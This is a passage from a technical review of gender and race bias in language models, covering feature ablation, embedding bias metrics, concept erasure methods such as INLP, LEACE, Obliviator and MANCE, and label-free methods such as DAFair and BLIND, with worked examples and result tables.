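Results differed for education, where divergence was measured from US statistics on the education of people in each occupation rather than from an equal split. Ablating features chosen by attribution raised the divergence by 75.5 per cent, from 1.692 to 2.969, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Its answers for counsellors went from 75 per cent "Master" to 86 per cent "Bachelor". Choosing features by correlation worked better and lowered the divergence to 1.172. However, it also changed the answers for lawyers from 100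 per cent "Doctoral" to a mixture with 29 per cent "Bachelor", which is hardly an improvement, since lawyers normally need a law degree. Interventions on one attribute also affected others, as when ablating the attribution features for gender and occupation raised the education divergence to 2.266.

It is unclear what the ablated features do. The top ones responded to numbers, dates, computer code and technical language, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. But the prompts contained only short lists, and the features may have helped the model produce them. One gender ablation supports this second explanation, because it raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, by 70.5 per cent. When the prompts asked for the label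 before the name or occupation, every ablation of race features increased racial stereotyping and reduced recognition.

Results were more encouraging on Winogender, a coreference test similar to WinoBias that uses ordinary sentences. On the 240 sentences that go against an occupational stereotype, attribution raised accuracy from 69.6 to 79.6 per cent. The other selection methods raised it to at least 78.3 per cent, so the choice of method made little difference here.

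All the ablations used English text and a single family of models. A smaller Gemma model recognised race in only 61.8 per cent of names, too few for a clear test, and the sparse autoencoders available for Llama did not give usable attributions. Assigning a race to the word "engineer" also differs from deciding whether to interview an engineer.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to studying a decision about a person. It tested biography classifiers trained on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the training data did not separate occupation from gender. After selected features were removed, gender leakage on a balanced test set was near 50 per cent, the level of chance, and the classifiers could still identify the occupations.

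### Associations and decisions in current models

A strong association does not always affect a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames, some of which people there associate with the upper class. In one task, each model divided 100 points among universities or schools of different status for a given surname. In another, it scored candidates for academic places, jobs, fellowships or legal aid. The candidates' profiles differed only in surname.

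Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common surnames, but it scored the candidates practically the same. In five of the eight models, Abdullah X could rule out a difference larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less precise or close to that limit. Across the models, the correlation between association and effect on the decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). This correlation is weaker evidence than the near-zero effects themselves, because with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the effects were so small that there was little for the associations to predict.

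The same model may use an attribute in one setting and ignore it in another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, they found very little bias. They then kept the warnings but added a company's name, its description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

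They traced these differences to the models' representations. They computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial examples, then moved each hidden state to the midpoint between the two groups along those directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. By the causal definition, the open models they edited were using race and gender in the realistic setting. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard University, whose students are mostly Black.

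Training after pretraining can also change how much an attribute affects a model's decisions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), each model made 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates. The coefficient for being female was 0.026 in base models and 0.119 in versions trained to follow instructions.

Sometimes a model makes too little use of information about a group. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked Mistral-7B to predict how groups of Americans, defined by pairs of traits such as age and party, would answer survey questions. Predictions from a probe on one small component were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of their error.

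### Whether embedding measures predict unfair decisions

If bias in embeddings reliably predicted bias in applications, developers could measure the embeddings and skip the harder test of the application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether it does, using hundreds of models built on static embeddings. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors for words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. For each version, they measured the embeddings' WEAT effect size and the gaps in the finished system's errors.

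The two measures had no consistent relationship. For English coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments shared with other words. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in recall was positive for one way of changing the embeddings and negative for the other. For Spanish hate speech, there was no positive correlation for gender, and there was one for migrants only under very restricted conditions.

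Part of the explanation is that WEAT and the application tests often used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system's F1 score differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences.

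Orgad and colleagues obtained a more positive result with compression, a measure of how easily a probe can extract gender. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on differently prepared biographies and compared compression with several measures of unfairness. One measure was the correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and its share of women. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gaps follow the occupations' gender balance exactly. They then froze each encoder, retrained only the top layer on the original biographies and measured again.

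| Training biographies | Compression of gender | Correlation of gaps with share of women | After retraining the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by leaving examples out | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed of names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Leaving examples out greatly reduced this form of unfairness but barely changed compression. Most of the unfairness returned once the top layer was trained on unbalanced data again. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. They also trained a top layer on balanced data without changing the pretrained encoder, and the system still became fairer. This is clear evidence that a classifier can treat groups more equally while its vectors encode gender as strongly as before.

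Compression predicted unfairness better in some tests than in others. In coreference, it explained 82 per cent of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and other sentences. In occupation prediction, it explained only 5 per cent of the variation in the total true positive rate gap before retraining and 45 per cent after. These percentages are based on only four ways of preparing the data for each task, repeated with different random starting points.

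The negative result with WEAT and the positive one with compression are compatible because they concern different measurements. WEAT compares fixed lists of words, while Orgad and colleagues ran their probe on the kind of text the system had to process. In coreference, the probe predicted an occupation's stereotypical gender with the pronoun hidden, which is almost exactly the association that causes the errors. Contextual embeddings are not the main reason for the difference, since a contextual version of WEAT, applied to the same RoBERTa models, explained only 25 per cent of the variation in the coreference gap and at most 8 per cent of the variation in any occupation prediction measure.

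The result depended on the choice of text. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but measured compression on a different dataset from the one used for the task. The relationship disappeared, with compression explaining only 2.5 per cent of the variation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points in the same direction. It used one measure for both the pretrained model and the task, and found that bias carried over.

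Even a strong correlation would not establish that extractable gender causes unfairness. Changing the training biographies can affect both the encoder and the top layer, so the two measures may change together without one causing the other. Direct interventions are better evidence. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) altered gender in the input embeddings of an older kind of language model and found that bias in its later behaviour also changed. For a developer comparing versions of one classifier, high compression on the task's own texts is a useful warning that unfairness may return when someone retrains the top layer, but it does not measure the size of the gap in the current decisions.

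## Removing group information when labels are available

Orgad and colleagues found that unfairness can return when someone retrains the top layer, because the vectors still contain gender information. Erasure methods try to prevent this by removing such information from the vectors. They need a group label for every training text, but once fitted, they can edit the vectors of new texts without labels. These methods are the standard that methods without labels try to match.

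Whether an edit has erased group information depends on the class of classifiers used to test for it. For example, a small neural network may still be able to predict gender from edited embeddings when linear probes cannot.

### Projecting out a direction

The simplest edit flattens the space along one direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from men towards women. The product u·x measures how far a vector x lies along u, and subtracting that amount gives

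x' = x − (u·x)u

Suppose an encoder represents each biography with only two numbers, and u = (0.6, 0.8). If a female surgeon's biography is encoded as x = (2, 1), then u·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The table gives the same calculation for four kinds of biography.

| Biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Male surgeon | (−0.4, −2.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |
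| Female nurse | (0.4, 2.2) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Male nurse | (−2, −1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Female and male surgeons now have the same vector, and so do female and male nurses. A classifier can still tell surgeons from nurses.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe to predict gender and uses the probe's weights as the direction u. Other directions may predict gender too, so INLP trains a new probe on the edited vectors, projects out its direction, and repeats until new probes do little better than the majority baseline.

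Repeated rounds can remove information about occupation when it is correlated with gender. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of women and men, but 80 per cent of the women are nurses and 80 per cent of the men are surgeons. The first round produces the vectors in the table. A second probe can then predict gender with 80 per cent accuracy from occupation alone, so the second round removes the direction that separates surgeons from nurses. Every vector becomes (0, 0), and the occupation is lost. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is more gradual, but each round can remove information that the task needs.

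Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2023), replaces the repeated training with one calculation. It starts with the covariance between the vectors xᵢ and the group labels zᵢ:

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

An entry of C is far from zero when one of the numbers in the vector tends to rise or fall with the label. Singular value decomposition then factors C into USVᵀ, where the columns of U are directions in the space of vectors, ordered by how strongly they vary with the labels. SAL keeps only the leading columns in U and removes those directions:

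x' = (I − UUᵀ)x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With two groups, C is a multiple of the difference between the women's average vector and the men's, so SAL removes the direction of that difference. Some later versions of SAL don't need a label for each text.

### LEACE and its guarantee

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), also uses the difference between the averages but changes the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, its edit is

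x' = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the women's average minus the men's, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The fraction measures how far a vector leans towards the women, allowing for correlations between its numbers. In the example with unequal occupations, it is 0.5 for every woman and −0.5 for every man. LEACE therefore moves all the women by half of d in one direction and all the men by half of d in the other, which makes the two averages equal.

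| Biography | Share of the data | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | 10% | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.28, −0.96) |
| Male surgeon | 40% | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.32, −0.24) |
| Female nurse | 40% | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−1.28, 0.96) |

Surgeons and nurses stay on opposite sides of (0, 0), so a classifier can still predict the occupation.

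Belrose and colleagues proved that once the groups have the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under logistic loss or any other convex loss. They also proved that, of all linear edits that equalize the averages, LEACE changes the vectors least, as measured by average squared distance.

LEACE's guarantee concerns loss, so a linear classifier can still beat the majority baseline in accuracy. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) slightly overstates the guarantee by saying that none can. In the example, calling everyone on the surgeons' side a man and everyone on the nurses' side a woman is right 80 per cent of the time. Training a logistic probe does not produce this rule, because the exceptions lie four times as far from the boundary as the typical cases, so the loss from getting them wrong cancels out the gain from the rest.

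A larger limitation is that the four kinds of biography in the example still have four different vectors after LEACE, so a nonlinear probe could identify everyone's gender perfectly.

### When the groups have the same average

Linear methods can also leave the vectors unchanged. This happens with the earlier layout, known as XOR, which has women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The groups have the same average, so d and C are zero. SAL therefore finds no direction to remove, and LEACE changes none of the vectors. A logistic probe gives everyone a 50 per cent probability of being a woman, so INLP has nothing to project out.

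A probe with a hidden layer can still recover the group from the product of the two numbers, which is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. (A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four clusters correctly, but training with a convex loss does not choose it.)

Avitan and colleagues found a similar result with real biographies. They applied LEACE to middle-layer vectors from thirteen language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, then trained a small neural network to predict gender from the edited vectors. Its accuracy averaged 74.3 per cent, compared with a majority baseline of 53.9 per cent, and ranged from the baseline for Gemma-3-12B to 88.9 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B.

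Part of the remaining signal resembles the XOR pattern. The two numbers in that example rise and fall together for women and move in opposite directions for men, so the groups have different covariances even though their averages are equal. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most, average accuracy fell to 68.7 per cent. That still left plenty of information for any later nonlinear step, such as a classifier with a hidden layer.

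### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to remove whatever a neural network can find, including nonlinear patterns. Elazar and Goldberg added a second classifier, the adversary a, to their system c(h(x)). The adversary learns to predict the author's group z from the vector h(x). The encoder and the task classifier learn to minimise

L = L_task(c(h(x)), y) − λL_group(a(h(x)), z)

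The minus sign means that the encoder's loss falls as the adversary's predictions get worse, and λ sets the weight of this term relative to the task loss. Meanwhile, the adversary keeps training to improve those predictions.

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary's accuracy fell to about chance. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, an attacker, on its vectors, the attacker recovered the attribute substantially better than chance. The encoder had only learned to hide the attribute from one particular adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the vectors changed, while the attacker could learn from fixed vectors.

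Researchers now usually train fresh attackers before reporting that an attribute has been removed, but a single type of attacker can still fail to detect it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested a simplified version of their own erasure method, which trains one encoder in a single step. Neural network attackers performed at chance on its vectors, but a support vector machine reached about 80 per cent. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, those attackers did about as well as the support vector machine, which showed that the original vectors had contained the information in a form that was hard for the networks to learn.

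### Bias that is hidden but recoverable

Directly editing embeddings can also make bias seem to be removed when it isn't. For static embeddings, *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) proposed removing the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that words with similar gender stereotypes still lay close together after this edit. The stereotype could therefore be recovered from a word's neighbours, even though measurements along the gender direction no longer detected it.

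Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, looked for the same problem in contextual embeddings from the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. They compared the original models with three treatments:

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped.
- Context-debias retrains the model to make the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words.
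- Sent-debias finds the main gender directions from pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, then projects them out of the model's output.

These treatments get their gender information from word lists instead of labelled texts, but the test also applies to methods that use labels. Tokpo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors of gendered words such as "she" and "father", holding some words out to check that it had learned gender and not just those words. They applied the probe to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. The table shows how often the probe's answer matched the stereotype and how confident it was. Confidence is the average distance of its probability from 0.5, so 0.20 means odds of about 70 to 30 and 0.02 means about 52 to 48. The last column gives the true positive rate gap after training the models to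 classify biographies.

| Model | Matches stereotype | Confidence | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 78% | 0.20 | 0.135 |
| BERT, CDA | 75% | 0.16 | 0.132 |
| BERT, Context-debias | 62% | 0.16 | 0.140 |
| BERT, Sent-debias | 76% | 0.02 | 0.132 |
| ALBERT, original | 83% | 0.33 | 0.138 |
| ALBERT, CDA | 63% | 0.12 | 0.142 |
| ALBERT, Context-debias | 63% | 0.19 | 0.137 |
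| ALBERT, Sent-debias | 82% | 0.02 | 0.145 |

Sent-debias reduced the probe's confidence almost to zero but barely changed its accuracy. The difference between stereotypically male and female words had shrunk but was still systematic. A later classifier can give a small difference a large weight, so shrinking it offers little protection.

Context-debias removed more of the information. The probe's answers matched the stereotype 62 per cent of the time. A probe that always answered "male" would score close to that, at 59 per cent, if each word counted equally, because the lists contain about 30 male and 21 female words. Even so, none of the three treatments changed the true positive rate gap by more than the margin of error, which was about 0.02 to 0.03 in most cases.

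Sent-debias made the occupation classifier much less sensitive to explicitly gendered words such as "she". Swapping these words in a biography changed the original BERT classifier's probabilities by 0.051 on average, but by only 0.007 after Sent-debias. The classifier's gap still remained at 0.132. Specialisms and other indirect cues could account for this, since they stay in the text when the gendered words change.

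A developer would have reached opposite conclusions about which method reduced bias in BERT, depending on the association measure used. Context-debias cut the effect size on a contextual version of WEAT from 1.675 to 0.260, but increased a score based on the method of Kurita and colleagues from 1.301 to 1.650. Sent-debias left the effect size at 1.675 and lowered the other score to 0.514.

### How complete erasure limits accuracy

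The 2026 methods aim to make the vectors statistically independent of the group, so that no classifier of any kind can predict the group from them. When the group is correlated with the task labels, this also removes some information useful for the task, and better engineering cannot avoid that loss.

In the earlier example, 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are surgeons. If the vectors contain no information about gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of women and men as surgeons. If that share is 50 per cent, the classifier mislabels at least 30 per cent of each group, so its accuracy is at most 70 per cent. No other share allows a higher overall accuracy.

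Complete erasure may open a true positive rate gap. If the classifier labels 50 per cent of each group as surgeons, it can correctly identify at most 50 of every 80 male surgeons, or 62.5 per cent, but it could identify every female surgeon. Independence makes women and men equally likely to receive each label, whereas equal true positive rates require the classifier to recognise equal shares of the women and men who belong in a class.

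Removing group information lowers task accuracy more when the group is strongly correlated with the label. Akbari and colleagues erased race from vectors of the Twitter dialect data until attackers could predict it with about 55 per cent accuracy. When each sentiment was split evenly between the dialects, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

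### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For n texts,

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity between every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity between their group labels, and H subtracts the averages. The score is high when pairs from the same group are systematically either more similar or less similar than pairs from different groups.

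The XOR layout shows why HSIC detects more than covariance does. Suppose a Gaussian measure of similarity is 1 for identical points and 0.5 for neighbouring corners. It is then 0.25 for opposite corners. The average similarity is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 within a group and 0.5 between groups, so HSIC is positive even though the covariance is zero. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the groups are independent.

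Obliviator repeats two steps. It first trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and the group labels while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors and, if available, the occupation labels. It then selects functions of the output that preserve as much of this useful information as possible and have no covariance with the group. The result becomes the input for the next round.

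In papers on erasure, an "unsupervised" method is one that does not use task labels. The term can mislead, because unsupervised Obliviator still requires a gender label for every person.

Akbari and colleagues tested each edit with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the accuracy of the most successful classifier. On biographies, Obliviator reduced gender accuracy almost to the majority baseline. The best of the other methods left it 8 points above that baseline with the vectors of an unmodified BERT, and 14 points above with a BERT fine-tuned for the task. The other methods included INLP and, for the fine-tuned model, the adversarial method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues.

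The root mean square of the true positive rate gaps fell from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek, a larger language model. This is good evidence that erasure can make decisions fairer, although lower accuracy may explain part of the drop.

Erasing gender lowered occupation accuracy less when BERT was fine-tuned for the task. Partway through erasure, when gender accuracy was about 60 per cent, occupation accuracy was still around 85 per cent. Obliviator's training is not guaranteed to reach independence, and Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

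### An autoencoder that receives the group

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a different way to preserve useful information. An encoder e turns the original vector x into an edited vector z. A decoder d then tries to reconstruct x from z and the person's group c. Training minimises

L = average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λHSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the group label as input, so the encoder doesn't have to store it. The first term rewards keeping all other information, and the second penalises any group information that remains.

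The theoretical argument uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. If z is independent of the group, the information it preserves about the original vector is

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The first term depends only on the data. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the original vector given the edited vector and the group. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so no other vector independent of the group could preserve more information. With both perfect reconstruction and exact independence, the group cannot be recovered from the edited vector and no other information is lost.

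Training may not reach the ideal result that this guarantee describes. The proof also assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of the group, which is false for biographies because occupation is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and study it with artificial data in which one of three useful quantities becomes increasingly correlated with the group. Attackers stayed at chance throughout. The encoder preserved the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly but gradually lost the correlated one, which is consistent with the example of surgeons and nurses.

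On biographies encoded by BERT, the autoencoder reduced gender accuracy to about 56 per cent and kept occupation accuracy at about 74 per cent, without using occupation labels. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept occupation accuracy at about 56 per cent without those labels and 61 per cent with them. The autoencoder also did better with three other language models. With DeepSeek, for example, it kept occupation accuracy at 76 per cent at a gender accuracy of about 57 per cent, while Obliviator kept roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

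The main comparison used neural networks as attackers, but not the support vector machines that had revealed weaknesses in the simplified Obliviator. Simai and colleagues also ran other probes and a direct test of independence, but the exact size of the advantage in the main comparison still depends on what those networks could learn.

### Following the natural variation of the vectors

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, repeatedly trains a neural network to predict gender and moves each vector in the direction that weakens the prediction. An unrestricted move could damage other information by producing a vector unlike any that the language model normally computes. MANCE therefore takes the vector's nearest neighbours among the original vectors, finds the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the move that lies along those directions. Each move covers at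 most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. Across the thirteen language models, it reduced average gender accuracy to the majority baseline of 53.9 per cent and lowered occupation accuracy by only 1.4 points. With the loss of occupation accuracy limited to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced gender accuracy to chance in twelve of the models, while Obliviator did so in none.

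Restricting the moves seems important. Without the restriction, attackers were still 6 to 10 points above the baseline on average, in tests that also covered two other attributes.

MANCE does not guarantee nonlinear erasure, and there is reason to doubt that it removed gender completely. If a classifier can still predict most people's occupations, and its predictions match how women and men are actually distributed across occupations, those predictions should reveal something about gender. A loss of only 1.4 points is hard to reconcile with complete independence from gender unless the original occupation predictions were weakly related to it.

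The attackers may have been too weak. Each was a small network trained on 7,200 biographies for at most 200 steps, and many scored exactly the majority baseline, as a network does when it gives everyone the same answer. Avitan and colleagues also chose each method's best round using the same test data they reported results on, which makes erasure look more successful than it would be on new data. The experiment therefore does not establish that gender is unrecoverable, though MANCE++ may well remove more gender information than earlier methods for the same loss of accuracy.

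The table summarises the results on biographies. The first three rows are from the BERT comparison by Simai and colleagues. The last row is an average over other models and uses a different attacker, so its figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

| Method | Guarantee against nonlinear attackers | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator without occupation labels | None for the trained encoder | About 56% | About 56% |
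| Obliviator with occupation labels | None for the trained encoder | About 56% | About 61% |
| Autoencoder | Only with perfect reconstruction and independence | About 56% | About 74% |
| MANCE++ | None | 53.9% | 1.4 points below the original |

All of these methods use a gender label for every training biography. Akbari and colleagues suggest that an existing AI model could supply missing labels, but they did not test how errors in those labels would affect erasure.

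## Mitigation from names and descriptions of the groups

Erasure methods use labelled texts to find where a model's vectors encode a group. A developer without labels has to locate the encoding another way, or reduce bias without locating it. The table sorts methods by what they require, roughly from most to least.

| What the developer needs | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| A group label for every text | The gender of the person in each biography | INLP, RLACE, IGBP, SAL, LEACE, Obliviator, MANCE, demographics detector |
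| A few labels | The gender of 1,000 people | SemiDAFair, Just Train Twice |
| Word lists | "she" and "he", "nurse" and "engineer" | Gender swapping, scrubbing, word-list projection, identity-term reweighting |
| Names or descriptions of the groups | "This biography is about a woman" | DAFair, projection from prompts, context injection |
| Group shares | 40 per cent of the biographies are about women | AMSAL |
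| A proxy for each text | A first name or a user profile | Name embeddings, H-SAL |
| Nothing about the groups | – | BLIND, MABR |

The order is only approximate. For example, a proxy requires information about every text, whereas a group's share is a single number. Requirements also vary within the first row. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen) found that SAL needs relatively few labels, and two later versions of SAL need none. AMSAL (Shao and colleagues) uses group shares instead, and H-SAL, from *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses people's descriptions of themselves.

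### How DAFair works

DAFair finds the groups using only descriptions and the encoder's own vectors, so it is the most direct test of the argument. Iskander and colleagues call the descriptions prototype texts. They come in pairs, such as "A prominent male figure in history" and "A prominent female figure in history". While BERT learns to predict occupations, DAFair calculates a penalty for each biography in four steps:

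1. It picks four of the ten pairs at random and takes BERT's vectors for them. In each pair, call the woman's vector a and the man's vector b.
2. It computes the dot product of the biography's vector x with each prototype, which gives two similarities, x·a and x·b.
3. It converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function: p = exp(x·a) / (exp(x·a) + exp(x·b)).
4. It measures how far the shares are from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

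Training then minimises the usual task loss plus the four divergences, weighted by λ:

L = L_task + λ Σ KL

Suppose a biography has a similarity of 2 to the woman's prototype and 1 to the man's. Softmax turns these into shares of 0.731 and 0.269, and the penalty is 0.731 ln 1.462 + 0.269 ln 0.538, or about 0.111. With similarities of 3 and 0, the penalty would be about 0.502. The penalty is zero when the two similarities are equal and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693.

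The weight λ starts at zero and rises during training. Because fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors, DAFair runs the prototype texts through the encoder again every 200 batches.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses descriptions in a similar way for models such as CLIP, which represents images and texts in the same space. It computes directions from prompts that describe the bias and projects them out of the text vectors, without retraining the model. This improved image classification accuracy across groups and made image generators' output more diverse.

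### What the penalty leaves untouched

The softmax share depends only on the difference between the two similarities, which is x·(a − b), where x is the biography's vector and a and b are the prototypes. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when x is orthogonal to a − b. Projecting out a direction creates the same condition, but here the direction comes from two sentences instead of labelled biographies, and training only pushes the vectors towards orthogonality.

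The penalty does not affect anything orthogonal to that direction. If a = (1, 1) and b = (−1, 1), then a − b = (2, 0), and a biography has no penalty when its first number is zero. If all the women's biographies were at (0, 1) and all the men's at (0, −1), none would have a penalty, but a linear probe could identify everyone's gender from the second number. That number might represent whether a biography is about midwifery or emergency nursing, which none of the prototypes mention. All ten pairs span at most ten dimensions of BERT's 768-dimensional space.

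The penalty can also be positive when there is no gender difference to remove. If every biography had 0.5 as its first number, each would have a penalty of 0.111. The prototypes measure whether a text resembles one description more than another, and all the biographies might resemble one description more for reasons unrelated to gender, such as their wording.

Fine-tuning might also change the vectors of the prototypes instead of those of the biographies. If it gave "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman" nearly the same vector, the penalty would almost vanish even if the biographies still differed by gender. Iskander and colleagues could have checked this by measuring how well a − b separates real biographies of women and men. They did not report this measurement, so their evidence for the second premise is indirect.

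The premise is shakier still for the tweets, because even prototypes such as "A message filled with [sentiment] from a black communicator" are in standard English. (The published list appears to have its two column headings swapped, but this makes no difference, because the penalty treats the groups symmetrically.)

### DAFair's results

Iskander and colleagues compared DAFair with ordinary fine-tuning and with two methods that use no group labels in training, BLIND and Just Train Twice. The table gives the results with BERT, averaged over five runs. Each gap is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rate between groups, multiplied by 100.

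| Method | Occupation accuracy | Occupation gap | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.43% | 14.66 | 79.18% | 25.34 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.34% | 14.19 | 78.08% | 23.67 |
| BLIND | 82.52% | 13.76 | 76.45% | 22.68 |
| DAFair | 82.32% | 12.29 | 77.20% | 21.72 |

DAFair reduced the gap by 16 per cent for occupations and 14 per cent for sentiment, but lowered accuracy by one to two points. With DeBERTa, it reduced the gap by about 11 per cent on both tasks. These results support the weaker reading of the argument's conclusion, but most of the gap remains.

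DAFair's lead over BLIND is fairly clear for occupations. For sentiment it is only about one point, and BLIND's results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs. BLIND also did better than DAFair on the three other fairness measures Iskander and colleagues applied to the tweets with BERT.

A single pair of prototypes lowered the occupation gap to 13.11 and the sentiment gap to 22.69. These reductions are about two thirds and three quarters, respectively, of those with four pairs. Using eight pairs instead of four made little difference.

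Iskander and colleagues compared DAFair without labels to three erasure methods that use them: INLP and RLACE, which remove linear information, and IGBP, which also targets nonlinear information. DAFair had a smaller gap than these methods when they had up to 100 labelled tweets or 1,000 labelled biographies. The erasure methods had the smaller gap when they had 1,000 labelled tweets or 100,000 labelled biographies. For the tweet task, the descriptions therefore replace only a small amount of labelled data, since labelling 1,000 tweets is a modest job for a developer who is allowed to do it and can establish the authors' groups.

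A variant called SemiDAFair builds better prototypes from a few labelled texts. It splits these texts into several parts and uses each group's average vector in each part as a prototype. When labels were scarce, it also did better than the erasure methods.

### BLIND, which knows no groups

BLIND is based on the idea that a classifier that relies on gender will classify some texts easily and make predictable mistakes on others. For instance, it might easily recognise male surgeons but miss many female ones. Orgad and Belinkov therefore train a second classifier, the success detector, to predict whether the main classifier will get the answer right. The detector is given the text's vector but not the correct occupation. If it confidently predicts success or failure, BLIND gives the text less weight, on the assumption that the main classifier is using a shortcut.

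Let p be the probability that the main classifier gives to the correct occupation, and q the probability that the detector gives to what actually happened, success or failure. The loss for one text is

L = −(1 − q)^γ ln p

where γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, a text whose outcome the detector predicts with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and so counts 25 times as much. The detector trains alongside the main classifier, but its own loss does not change the encoder.

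BLIND cannot distinguish between predictable successes that come from a demographic shortcut and those that have other causes. A biography may be easy because it is clearly written, or because it describes a professor, the most common occupation in the data.

The detector was also poor at predicting whether the main classifier would succeed. With BERT, it was 85 per cent accurate on biographies and 76 per cent on tweets. A detector that always predicted success would have done almost as well, because the main classifier was right about 83 and 76 per cent of the time. Orgad and Belinkov nevertheless call the detector's accuracy non-trivial. It correctly predicted the outcome for 95 per cent of the biographies that the main classifier got right, but for only 33 per cent of those it got wrong. BLIND therefore mostly reduces the weight of texts that the main classifier already handles correctly.

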